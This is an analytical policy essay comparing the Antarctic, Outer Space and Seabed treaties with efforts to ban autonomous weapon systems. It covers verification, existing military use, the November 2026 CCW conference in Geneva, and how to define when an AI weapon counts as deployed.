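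The talks of 1987–89 are better evidence for the theory. American officials stressed that a ban would need inspections on the ground, but they would not accept the risk of opening their own space systems to the Soviets. In the same period, the two governments agreed to very intrusive inspections of missiles, first under the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles and then under the 1991 START treaty. Hostility between them can't explain why they could accept inspectors for missiles but not for space systems.

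Orbit was the same place throughout, so geography can't fully explain why the 1967 Outer Space Treaty succeeded. But the effect of technology is hard to isolate, because the proposed rule changed too. The treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit, whereas the later talks concerned anything that could disable a satellite, a much vaguer category. A ban on anti-satellite weapons might have been difficult even in 1965. Gleason (2024), who thinks American policymakers are too ready to call space agreements unverifiable, treats verification as depending on a treaty's terms, the technology for checking them and the trust between the parties. On that view, whether other states can see a violation in a given place depends partly on what states have agreed to keep out of it.

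Even the nuclear ban has become harder to rely on. In 1962 a single American nuclear test damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. There are now more than 48,600 tracked objects in space, and most satellites fly in low orbits with little protection against radiation. Porteous cites a study for the American military which found that one small nuclear explosion at high altitude could disable every unprotected satellite in low orbit within weeks or months. The officials of 1966 had assumed that one bomb would not matter. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which President Putin denied. The treaty has no procedure for settling the dispute, and it allows visits to moon bases but not inspections of satellites.

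Porteous believes that modern sensors have removed the technical obstacles, leaving only political ones. The Secure World Foundation's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), to which she contributed, is more cautious. It predicts that no single method will be enough and recommends combining tracking data, radiation measurements, inspections and commercial sensors. Only a handful of countries have advanced tracking systems, as its co-publisher, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, notes, so most governments would have to trust someone else's account, much as smaller states feared on the seabed. Telling a bomb from a legitimate nuclear power source is also a problem.

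### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone. They think military AI systems will probably look the same as civilian ones, because any sign of their purpose will lie deep in the software. Inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings to tell them apart. But armed forces and companies are likely to use AI so widely that even a limited look at one algorithm might reveal weaknesses in many other systems or give away commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect this problem to remain even after the technology matures and people better understand what AI can do in war.

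Vaynman and Volpe's data do not test this extension of their theory. The data set contains only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. It leaves out components, methods of production, and enabling technologies such as electricity and the internal combustion engine. AI as a whole belongs with the excluded technologies. In an appendix, Vaynman and Volpe quickly rate 12 of the technologies they left out and find that ten, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, have both dead-zone properties. They excluded such cases partly to avoid making the evidence for their theory look stronger than it is. States have never seriously tried to limit most of these technologies, because they would gain little by it, so the absence of treaties is not evidence of whether inspection would have worked.

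The combustion engine also gives reason to doubt that a ban on one use of AI must fail. Engines are everywhere, and nobody can tell a military one from a civilian one with much confidence, yet states have limited the tanks and military aircraft that run on them. Inspectors under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe counted tanks, which they could recognise without identifying a special type of engine. A ban on one use of AI could likewise apply to a weapon that outsiders can recognise, even if they could never recognise the AI inside it.

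Other states may recognise a weapon as military and still be unable to tell whether it breaks a ban on autonomous weapon systems. Distinguishability, as Vaynman and Volpe define it, concerns the difference between military and civilian uses, but such a ban has to separate some military uses from others. A tank counts towards a limit on tanks whatever equipment it carries, whereas an autonomous tank may differ from a remotely driven one mainly in its software. Lamberth and Scharre observe that outsiders may be able to see a vehicle's sensors without knowing which algorithm it runs.

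The argument from size does not carry over well to military AI either. To put many nuclear launchers on the seabed, a state would have had to build and install each one. But a state that has software that can choose targets can copy it to a thousand missiles that already have suitable sensors and processors, so a large violation may be no easier to see than a small one.

### Three ways to check

Lamberth and Scharre accept that AI is hard to verify but do not think the problem is hopeless. Apart from controls on the chips and data centres used to train AI, they suggest inspecting the software, limiting physical features that outsiders can see, and making rules about how a system behaves.

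Outside observers could examine a weapon's software to check that it complies with an agreement. Nuclear inspections are a precedent, but nuclear technology was niche enough for states to tolerate inspectors. Access to software that recognises tanks would help anyone who wanted to disguise a tank from it. Lamberth and Scharre hope that privacy-preserving verification may eventually help by letting inspectors confirm that a program has some property without seeing the program. Porteous suggests something similar for warheads in orbit, where an instrument might confirm the presence of nuclear material without revealing a satellite's other secrets.

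Instruments can measure a warhead's physical signatures, such as the radiation it gives off. Whether a weapon leaves the choice of target to a person is much harder to define or test. Many AI systems are neural networks, which consist of very large sets of numbers, and an inspector can't simply read these numbers to learn how a weapon will behave in battle. Even after a perfect inspection, the owner could change the software.

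**Restricting features outsiders can see.** States could restrict a weapon's size, weight, range or payload instead of its software. If they feared swarms of small drones hunting people, they could ban all armed small drones, including those with a human pilot. Several Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missile, whether or not the missiles carried nuclear warheads, because other states could count missiles far more easily than they could discover what was inside them.

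Under this approach, an army must give up weapons nobody objects to in order to make the objectionable ones visible, and the more useful the unobjectionable weapons are, the less likely it is to agree. Small drones are also a poor example, because Vaynman and Volpe place drones in the dead zone from 2006 onward. Many military models resemble civilian ones, and a soldier can strap a grenade to a shop-bought drone. The approach should work better for large, specialised weapons that take time to build, such as an uncrewed bomber. It does nothing about AI with no distinctive physical form, such as a program in a headquarters that recommends targets.

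Governments could also agree on what a system may do, without restricting its software or the weapon itself. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how autonomous ships should act near other vessels, including how an armed ship should signal that it is about to escalate. Other navies could see whether a ship kept its distance without knowing what program was steering it. Vaynman and Volpe similarly conclude from their own theory that states may do better to manage conduct than to limit capabilities when a technology lies in the dead zone.

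Rules about behaviour need conduct that other states can observe, which excludes a good deal of military AI. A ship that behaves correctly today may behave differently after a software change, so a good record offers limited reassurance. Observers may also be unable to tell whether a person or a program made a decision, since a remote operator and an autopilot can steer the same course. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done, which may be tolerable for a near-collision at sea. But rules about behaviour are a poor substitute for a preemptive prohibition, because a state can obey all of them while fielding as many autonomous weapons as it likes.

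## Who is already there when the prohibition is proposed?

A ban is easier to agree on before armies depend on the weapon and before companies and other governments have an interest in it. None of the three places that states closed between 1959 and 1971 was completely empty at the time, and what the occupants had to lose strongly influenced each treaty.

### Twelve states, two superpowers and every coastline

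Twelve states took part in Antarctic research during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide scientific programme, and together set up more than 50 stations. Seven of the twelve claimed territory on the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentines at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party trying to land. In 1946–47 the United States Navy sent 13 ships and about 4,700 men to the region, partly to practise operating in extreme cold.

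The Antarctic ban was not entirely preemptive, since it ended military exercises of a kind that one signatory had already held. But no country's defence depended on Antarctica, and the treaty let all twelve states keep what they valued there. The stations stayed open, the American navy could go on supplying them, and no government had to abandon its claim. Any of the twelve could have stopped the treaty, because it could take effect only when all of them had ratified it.

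Orbit had fewer occupants. By January 1967 the Soviet Union and the United States had launched nearly everything in it. France had launched a satellite on its own rocket in 1965, while Britain and Canada had relied on American rockets. There was also a little private business. The telephone company AT&T owned Telstar, a satellite that relayed television pictures in 1962. But only the two superpowers could realistically have stationed nuclear weapons in orbit, so an agreement between them resolved most of the issue. Each had been photographing the other from space since the early 1960s, and the Outer Space Treaty did not ban their spy satellites.

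The seabed was much more crowded, because every country with a coast had an interest in it. Telegraph companies had been laying cables across it for a century, and oil companies were drilling offshore. In August 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed reserving the ocean floor for peaceful purposes. According to FAS, better technology and growing interest in undersea resources had raised fears of conflict there and of military bases that could launch nuclear weapons. The General Assembly set up a committee that December, and the question of weapons went to the disarmament negotiators in Geneva.

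### Microphones on the ocean floor

The Soviet draft treaty of 18 March 1969 would have banned all military use of the seabed beyond the coastal zone. It would also have opened all installations there to inspection by any party that granted the same right in return, a rule the Soviet negotiators modelled on the Outer Space Treaty.

The United States had a great deal to lose from this. Since the early 1950s its navy had been laying lines of hydrophones (underwater microphones) on the ocean floor to detect submarines, whose low-pitched engine and propeller noise can travel hundreds of miles through deep water. Cables carried the sound ashore, where analysts learned to recognise types of submarine by their noise and used bearings from several lines to estimate a submarine's position. The navy kept this network, the Sound Surveillance System, secret until 1991.

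The Soviet draft was the more ambitious of the two, but also more one-sided than it appeared. The Soviet Union had no hydrophone network in the open ocean on the scale of the American one, so it would have given up little under a complete ban, and its submarines would have become much harder for the Americans to find. The inspection rule would have hurt the Americans nearly as much, because Soviet captains who knew where the hydrophones lay could have tried to avoid them.

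The American draft of 22 May covered only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The American negotiators said the moon's inspection rules would not suit the seabed because no state claimed jurisdiction on the moon, whereas many claimed parts of the seabed and many activities there were "in progress or possible". The first moon landing was still two months away when they submitted their draft, so the moon had no bases to inspect. Inspectors on the seabed would have asked to see oil wells, cables and naval equipment, often in waters that some government regarded as its own.

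The superpowers submitted a joint draft in October 1969 and revised it three times in response to other governments. Coastal states worried about their rights and received assurances. The General Assembly approved the treaty on 7 December 1970 by 104 votes to 2. El Salvador and Peru voted against it, and Ecuador and France abstained. El Salvador, Peru and Ecuador all claimed seas 200 miles wide, so the treaty's promise to leave such claims unaffected evidently did not satisfy everyone.

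The remaining ban covered nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, where nobody had installed any. Neither superpower had to remove anything, and the hydrophones stayed in place. As a concession to governments that wanted a broader treaty, Article V bound the parties to work for further measures against an arms race on the seabed, but more than fifty years later there is still no such treaty.

It is hard to say how much the hydrophones mattered, because the United States also argued that nobody could verify a complete ban, and that objection alone might have produced the same narrow treaty. But the pattern is similar in orbit, where the superpowers agreed not to station bombs, which they had not done anyway, and kept the satellites they were using. States can still agree on a treaty for a place they already use if it lets them continue most of what they are doing there.

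### Who has a stake in military AI in 2026

Far more people and organizations use AI as a whole than were using the seabed when a ban on weapons there was proposed. Private companies develop the strongest models, and armed forces mostly buy or adapt them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. When the superpowers promised to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, they controlled nearly every rocket that could have put them there, but no two governments have similar control over AI.

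Open-weight models make control harder still. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool on Meta's Llama model. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company had no way to take back the copies.

Most users of AI would lose nothing if states banned only autonomous weapon systems. A student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay has no stake in whether a drone may choose its own targets. Such a ban would mainly affect the armed forces that have or want these weapons, along with their suppliers.

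That smaller group has been growing. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That February, Google had dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. A defence contract gives an AI company a customer that may not want strict limits. It doesn't by itself give the company a stake in autonomous weapons, because the contracts covered many kinds of work and some AI companies restrict what armies may do with their models.

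Soldiers already use AI to find targets. In February 2024 American forces used software from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies AI to drone and satellite images, to help locate targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. That April the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for human analysts. In both cases people approved the strikes, so a ban on autonomous weapon systems might not affect such software. But +972's sources said officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each target, which suggests that little human judgment was involved.

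Some weapons also steer themselves to a target or select one on their own. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits for drones under a Pentagon contract. The pilot picks a target and the kit steers the drone over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. This makes the drone similar to a homing missile, which most people would call a guided weapon. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, also finds its own target. It circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives on it without anyone approving that particular radar as a target.

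Reports from November 2026 differ on how autonomous the drones already in use are. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes semi-autonomous drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, with people still controlling them from a great distance. It cites a United Nations finding that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not widely. The activists have a reason to stress the danger, but both accounts could be true if NPR is describing the usual case and the activists are describing exceptions.

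A ban on autonomous weapon systems would no longer be wholly preemptive, because the Harpy already meets the usual definition of one. A ban could still come before armies use such weapons on a large scale, particularly against people. That would have some value, but it would differ from the ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed, where there were none to remove.

### Six days in Geneva

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion about autonomous weapons. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted governments to draft binding rules within a year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol, a treaty attached to the main convention.

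On 4 September, the last day of the preparatory expert talks, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that it was uncertain whether states would agree on anything. They did adopt the report containing the working definition, but Løvold describes it as heavily watered down.

Russia blocked the agenda at the opening session in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Observers attend the conference without being parties to the convention. The day before, Løvold (2026) had reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the custom of letting observer organisations speak, and that the dispute could take up a day or more of the five-day meeting.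 The United States then proposed spending five years discussing optional guidelines, NPR reports.

Most governments wanted much more than that. Midway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, notes that the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating one. The convention has 128 parties, so the count, though generous, suggests a large majority. About a dozen states supported finishing a protocol in one year, and a clear majority backed the proposal to finish it by 2028.

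The proposal then weakened in stages, which Løvold reconstructs as follows:

- By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, the mark of text that states have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which would mainly spell out existing law and add new rules "where appropriate". Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
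- During the night this became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
- At around 2:00 on Saturday morning the text offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions.
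- By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that criticised the result, and part of his account of the closed meeting comes from what delegates told him. It is undisputed, however, that the group of governmental experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument by consensus, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

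Under the changed wording, governments can satisfy the mandate to elaborate an instrument by drafting guidelines, whereas a mandate to negotiate a protocol would have committed them to bargaining over a treaty. Removing "prohibitions and restrictions" matters most for anyone hoping to prohibit a weapon in advance, because the experts can now complete their task without proposing a ban.

The Swiss ambassador who presided called the compromise a "significant step forward" and argued that the consensus rule had put an immediate treaty mandate out of reach. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also welcomed it but conceded that people might view it pessimistically. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026). Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, told ABC News that the decision amounted to two more years of delay.

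### The case against a treaty

The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons. Jurist also reports that Russia cited its own earlier paper, which said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

Russia's legal position has a reasonable argument behind it, whatever Russia's motives. The law of war already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks likely to cause them excessive harm, whatever weapon an army uses. A commander who releases a drone that cannot tell a bus from an armoured vehicle may already be breaking the law. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, the United States went further and argued that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties by making weapons more accurate. If that is right, a broad ban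 could forbid some of the less harmful weapons.

Supporters of a treaty reply that governments did not write the existing laws with automated targeting in mind. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that the commander remains responsible for ensuring that force is lawful, and that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. Both sides think the existing rules apply, but they disagree about whether those rules are enough when a commander can't predict which target a weapon will choose. If a commander acted in good faith and the weapon hit a school, it could be very difficult to show that anyone had committed a crime.

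Hinds also objects on moral grounds that an algorithm should not determine who lives and who dies, and she says better technology could not fix this. Evidence that autonomous weapons were more accurate than soldiers would therefore not answer her objection. But the objection is unlikely to persuade a government that judges weapons mainly by how many civilians they kill. More data about accuracy might settle part of the argument between Washington and the ICRC, but it probably won't settle this moral disagreement.

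Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that individuals, armed groups and criminals can easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons, and that these weapons are likely to spread. Campaigners see this as a reason to hurry, and it is a good one if a treaty would slow the spread. But it also somewhat weakens the case for a treaty, because criminal gangs would not be bound by it, and governments might be reluctant to give up weapons that their enemies could assemble from commercial parts.

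### Existing use or the consensus rule?

The simplest explanation for the result in Geneva is procedural. The CCW decides by consensus, so a few states were able to block a protocol that a majority wanted. If the conference had voted, the proposal would probably have passed. The General Assembly approved the seabed treaty by a vote, despite objections from El Salvador and Peru.

But the superpowers had written the seabed treaty together, whereas in 2026 the United States and Russia were the leading objectors. A vote in Geneva could have started negotiations without making either country join the resulting treaty. After the CCW failed to ban landmines, a group of governments negotiated a ban outside it in 1997, and others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to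 leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

The CCW's history is a better test, because its consensus rule has not always prevented a ban. Its first review conference opened in Vienna in September 1995 with two weapons on the agenda. Within weeks the delegates agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, which no army was using in any numbers. They could not agree on landmines, which armies around the world had laid by the million. When the conference resumed in 1996, it tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. The same forum considered both weapons under the same rule, so the rule can't explain the different outcomes.

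Existing use might make a weapon harder to ban, although comparing landmines with blinding lasers doesn't isolate that effect. Armies valued landmines far more than blinding lasers, and they had so many partly because they found them useful. A weapon that nobody has fielded may be easy to ban because nobody wants it much. The seabed example has the same problem, since missiles on the ocean floor had few advantages over missiles in submarines.

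In 2026 the objectors seem to have been protecting their future options at least as much as weapons they already had. ABC News reports that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop these weapons, whereas the Americans had defended their hydrophones as a system already in service. If the objectors had mainly been worried about existing weapons, they could have asked for an exemption and accepted a ban on the rest, as the United States did in 1969. Russia instead objected to any mention of prohibitions, even in a mandate that would have let it veto the final text.

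Russia may have refused for a more mundane reason. Løvold writes that the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions that would allow agreement to negotiations of any kind. Delegates suspected that this was a bargaining tactic, and it may have been. Either way, Russia's early-morning refusal is weak evidence about which weapons it wants to keep.

The consensus rule let so few states stop a protocol, and it would have given the same power to a state with no autonomous weapons. It doesn't explain why the objectors wanted to stop one. Existing use probably accounts for some of their reluctance, since both countries have spent years adding autonomous functions to their weapons and Russia is fighting a war in which drones are central. The rest seems to come from a judgement that autonomous weapons will be valuable, which a government can make before it has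 fielded any. A bargain like the one over the seabed would have to let armies keep the homing drones and radar-hunting munitions they already own, and ban some further kind of weapon that none of them has fielded or is counting on.

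## What counts as deployment?

If a ban let armies keep their present weapons but give up some future kind, states would need to agree on when a state breaks it. For orbit and the seabed, negotiators chose the moment a weapon arrives. For Antarctica, they prohibited military activity more generally, but also required governments to announce what they were bringing in.

### The verbs in the treaties

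States agree in Article IV of the *Outer Space Treaty* (1967) not to "place in orbit around the Earth" any object carrying nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, "install" such weapons on celestial bodies, or "station" them in space in any other manner. The verb "station" covers cases the others miss, such as a warhead circling the sun. Parties to the *Seabed Treaty* agree not to "emplant or emplace" such weapons, so they may neither bury one in the ocean floor nor set it down on top.

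These verbs all describe putting a physical object somewhere. A government can design a bomb for use in orbit, build it and store it beside a rocket without breaking the treaty. The rule is narrow, but governments could accept it without opening their laboratories and factories to anyone.

The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, a short history of the agreement, explains why the United States supported the 1963 UN resolution on bombs in orbit even though it had no provisions for verification. Officials estimated that American tracking systems could detect launches and devices in orbit. That estimate is compatible with the Joint Chiefs' later doubts about verification, because it is much easier to see a satellite go up than to find out what is inside it.

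The seabed ban is wider than the orbital one in that it also covers structures and launchers "specifically designed for storing, testing or using such weapons". An empty nuclear launcher on the ocean floor would therefore be a violation, but an empty satellite built to carry a bomb would not, because Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty applies only to objects that are carrying one.

*The Antarctic Treaty* prohibits "any measures of a military nature", a phrase that depends more on the nature of an activity than on whether an object has arrived. The treaty's examples, such as bases and weapons tests, are all things a state would have to do on the continent. Article VII also covers entry. Governments must give advance notice of their expeditions and of any military personnel or equipment they intend to bring. Inspectors may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time, and may examine ships and aircraft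 wherever they load or unload there.

### A warhead that stops short of a full orbit

An ordinary long-range missile crosses space without reaching orbital speed, so the treaty allows it. In the 1960s the Soviet Union developed a weapon that was harder to classify, the fractional orbital bombardment system. A rocket put a warhead into a low orbit, and a braking engine brought it down before it had gone once round the Earth. Soviet missiles on the usual route would have come over the Arctic, where American radars were positioned to detect them. An orbital warhead could take the long way round and arrive from the south.

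On 3 November 1967, 24 days after the Outer Space Treaty took effect, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that the Soviet Union seemed to be developing such a system. He did not accuse it of a violation, reasoning that the warhead would not complete an orbit and that the treaty did not prohibit development and testing.

McNamara had a strong argument about testing, since a test vehicle without a bomb is not an object carrying nuclear weapons. His other argument is more doubtful, because Article IV does not mention a complete circuit, and an object moving at orbital speed will keep going round until something slows it down. One could reply that "place" implies leaving the warhead in orbit, and that a bomb which stays up for less than one circuit is more like a missile in flight. The text doesn't settle the matter. The American government also had a reason to be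 lenient, because an accusation within a month could have badly damaged the new treaty.

The Soviet Union put 18 launchers for fractional orbital missiles into service from 1969. The US-Soviet SALT II treaty of 1979 banned these missiles by name, along with other means of putting nuclear weapons into orbit. The treaty never came into force, but the Soviet Union retired the launchers in the early 1980s.

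These launchers stood on Soviet soil, and no warhead left the ground in peacetime. Even on the strictest reading of Article IV, the Soviet Union would have broken the treaty only by launching a nuclear attack, when the violation would hardly have mattered. Negotiators had to ban the launchers to stop the weapon in advance.

### Soldiers and satellite dishes in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty's ban on military activity has an exception for soldiers and equipment serving peaceful purposes. Several research programmes would have struggled without it, because armed forces had the ships, aircraft and polar experience that the stations needed. A military crew landing supplies on the ice may be helping scientists or practising for a polar war, and an observer might not be able to tell the difference.

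In *Is Antarctica demilitarised?* (The Strategist, 2013), security scholar Sam Bateman argues that the continent is no longer demilitarised if "measures of a military nature" is read broadly. The United States and New Zealand, and occasionally Australia, send soldiers in support roles and report them to the other Antarctic Treaty parties. But civilian scientists and private contractors can also do military work, so Bateman considers the reporting requirement "rather meaningless" if it covers only people in uniform.

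Bateman's main worry is satellites. A ground station in Antarctica can both collect scientific data and help control satellites that guide weapons. He describes Kunlun, a Chinese station completed in 2009 on one of the highest parts of the ice sheet, as ideally suited to sending, receiving or intercepting satellite signals. He offers no evidence that Kunlun controls weapons, but his point about the treaty holds without it. If an army also starts using a dish that astronomers have used for years, nothing new has arrived on the continent, and a government may have nothing to announce.

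### Weapons in orbit in 2026

On 14 September 2026 the secretary of the US Air Force, Troy Meink, announced that the United States had "space control weapons" in orbit. According to the Secure World Foundation's *US has on-orbit space control weapons*, no American official had acknowledged this before. Officials had previously spoken of space systems that could interfere with other satellites. The foundation thinks the weapons are probably jammers or similar devices, because American policy is to avoid attacks that create debris.

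Conventional weapons in orbit don't violate Article IV, so the announcement had no consequences under the treaty's arms control rules. But it shows how little the outside world may learn from a launch. The satellites were already in orbit when Meink spoke, and he did not say how many there were or where. China responded by warning against an arms race, and Russia by calling for a binding treaty (O'Meara, 2026, *The U.S. Has Weapons in Space. Now What?*).

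The United States also wants to station hundreds or thousands of interceptors in orbit to destroy missiles in flight, as part of its Golden Dome missile defence programme. That network does not yet exist (Scoles 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). The Space Force has committed $3.2 billion to 12 companies and hopes to hold a first test in 2028 (AsiaOne 2026, *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, a Reuters report). Two contractors, SpaceX and Northrop Grumman, had completed ground tests by August (Mullick 2026, *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests*). A ban on orbital interceptors could therefore still come before the United States fields any.

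China may be ahead. Three people familiar with the event told Reuters that in late October a Chinese satellite, Shiyan-33, fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth. Nobody has said publicly whether it hit. China launched the satellite in March, and its state media described the mission as space-environment research. A public American catalogue recorded the launch, so anyone could have known that Shiyan-33 was in orbit, but not that it was armed.

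Private trackers did not notice the test when it happened. The tracking company LeoLabs later reviewed its data and found slight anomalies on 2 September and 27 October, but said these were not enough to establish a clear link to a weapons test (Novelly 2026, *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*). Independent observers also found that the satellite's path matched a reported missile test on 31 October, but nobody has confirmed a connection (Trevithick 2026, *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*). The Pentagon said it was aware of the incident. Some caution is sensible because the details come from anonymous sources at a time when Golden Dome faces resistance over its funding.

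If the reports are right, they also show that testing is hard to separate from deployment. An army can test a new gun on a range without issuing it to soldiers, but a state generally has to put a weapon that works from orbit into orbit to test it, and can then leave it there. A treaty that banned orbital interceptors but allowed tests would be very hard to enforce.

The suspected Russian nuclear weapon is a much clearer case under the treaty. In November 2026 the US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Russia was developing a satellite to carry one (David 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). Three days later, German media reported that NATO intelligence expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S before the end of the year. According to the same reports, engineers assembled the satellite several years ago and it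 is being kept near Moscow. The Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports unfounded, and the German government would not confirm them (Cook 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*).

If all of this is true, Russia could have had the satellite for years without violating Article IV, and would violate it on the day it launched the satellite with a warhead on board. The weakness of a rule about arrival is that other states can do little under the treaty until the weapon is already in orbit. But the rule also gives them a date to argue about in advance. William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, told Cook that public warnings by the head of Germany's Space Command suggested that the German government was trying to dissuade Russia through exposure. It would be harder to issue such a warning about a weapon with no recognisable day of arrival.

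An earlier Russian satellite, Cosmos-2553, is legal under the Outer Space Treaty unless it carries a nuclear weapon. Russia launched it in February 2022 into an unusual orbit about 2,000 kilometres up, and said it would test instruments under heavy radiation. According to InternetUA's *«Фізику не підробиш»* (2026), American intelligence suspects that the satellite was testing components for a nuclear anti-satellite weapon but was not itself a weapon. The article adds that the satellite has probably stopped working. If the treaty had used the wording later adopted for the seabed, a platform specifically designed to test such weapons might have been illegal.

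### Six stages of a military AI system

A military AI system passes through roughly six stages, though engineers often go back and repeat some of them.

| Stage | What happens | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| **Research** | Engineers work on a general problem, such as recognising vehicles in poor light | Published papers, which rarely show whether the use will be civilian or military |
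| **Training** | Computers build a model from large amounts of data | Perhaps a busy data centre, but not what the model is for |
| **Adaptation** | Engineers adjust the model with military data, such as pictures of tanks | Very little, since this may need only a modest number of computers |
| **Integration** | Engineers connect the model to a weapon's sensors, steering and trigger | Test flights, but not whether a person chose the target |
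| **Fielding** | Military units receive the weapon | The weapon and perhaps its numbers, but not its software |
| **Activation** | A crew switches the weapon on and sends it to attack | The attack, but often not who or what selected the target |

A ban on research or training would come early enough to prevent the weapon, but it would also restrict much civilian work. States might be able to monitor very large training runs, but a model that recognises tanks doesn't need one. Adaptation is usually the first stage with an obvious military purpose and also the easiest to hide.

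Integration looks more promising as a test of deployment because it resembles building the special launchers that the seabed treaty prohibits, but a weapon that waits for a person's approval needs nearly the same connections as one that fires on its own. In both, the sensor finds the target, the software marks it and an electronic signal sets off the warhead. An outsider can tell that a concrete silo on the ocean floor is meant for missiles, but a drone's wiring reveals much less about whether a person or the software will make the final decision.

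A ban on activation would resemble the strict reading of Article IV as applied to fractional orbital missiles. A state could legally own thousands of autonomous weapons and would break the rule only by using them. Such a rule could still save lives, and armies have kept some rules of this kind. But it would not prohibit possession in advance, and other governments would have to plan for the possibility that the rule would fail in war.

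Fielding is the closest equivalent to placing a bomb in orbit, and armed forces treat it as a distinct event. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Military AI can therefore have an identifiable moment of deployment, with a signed, dated record of the decision. But other states can't read that record, and the weapon they see in the field may have changed since officials approved it.

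### Removing the approval step

A hypothetical army fields 5,000 small armed drones, each with a camera and a program that marks possible targets. The drone sends a picture to an operator, who presses a button to approve or reject the strike, and it attacks only if the operator approves. If a ban on autonomous weapon systems required a person to choose every individual target, these drones would probably be legal under it.

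A year later the army is preparing for a war in which it expects heavy jamming. If the enemy cuts the radio link, the operator's approval will never arrive and the drone will be useless. The army's engineers therefore write an update that changes the condition for attacking but not the program that recognises targets. The drone will still request approval, but if it receives no reply within ten seconds, it will attack anyway. A later version might drop the request.

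Technicians could install this update overnight by cable or radio. The army would need no new factory, chips or test range. The drones would stay in their crates, so satellite images of the depot would look the same before and after. But on an ordinary understanding of the ban, the army would have fielded 5,000 autonomous weapons.

A treaty could avoid this result by defining the weapon by what it is capable of doing, as the CCW's working definition does. If "capable" includes what a drone could do after a small change to its software, the army broke the ban when it first issued the drones, which outsiders had a better chance of noticing than the software change. But the ban would then cover almost any armed drone that can recognise a target and attack on electronic command, even one whose operator approves every strike. Many governments that would sign a treaty against autonomous weapons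 would refuse one that broad. If "capable" refers only to the software installed at the time, the treaty is easier to accept, but outsiders can't see the violation when it happens.

Inspections alone would not solve the problem. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a state could update its software after the inspectors leave, far more quickly and easily than it could build another missile or enrichment plant. Before the next visit, the army could easily reinstall the version that waits for approval, whereas a navy that had put a nuclear launcher on the seabed would have to send ships to retrieve it.

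If the drones kept finding and hitting new targets in battle while the enemy was jamming their radio links, outside observers would suspect that nobody was approving the strikes. A guidance kit that homes in on a target chosen before the jamming began could produce similar results, so the evidence would be open to dispute. It would also come too late to prevent the weapon from entering service.

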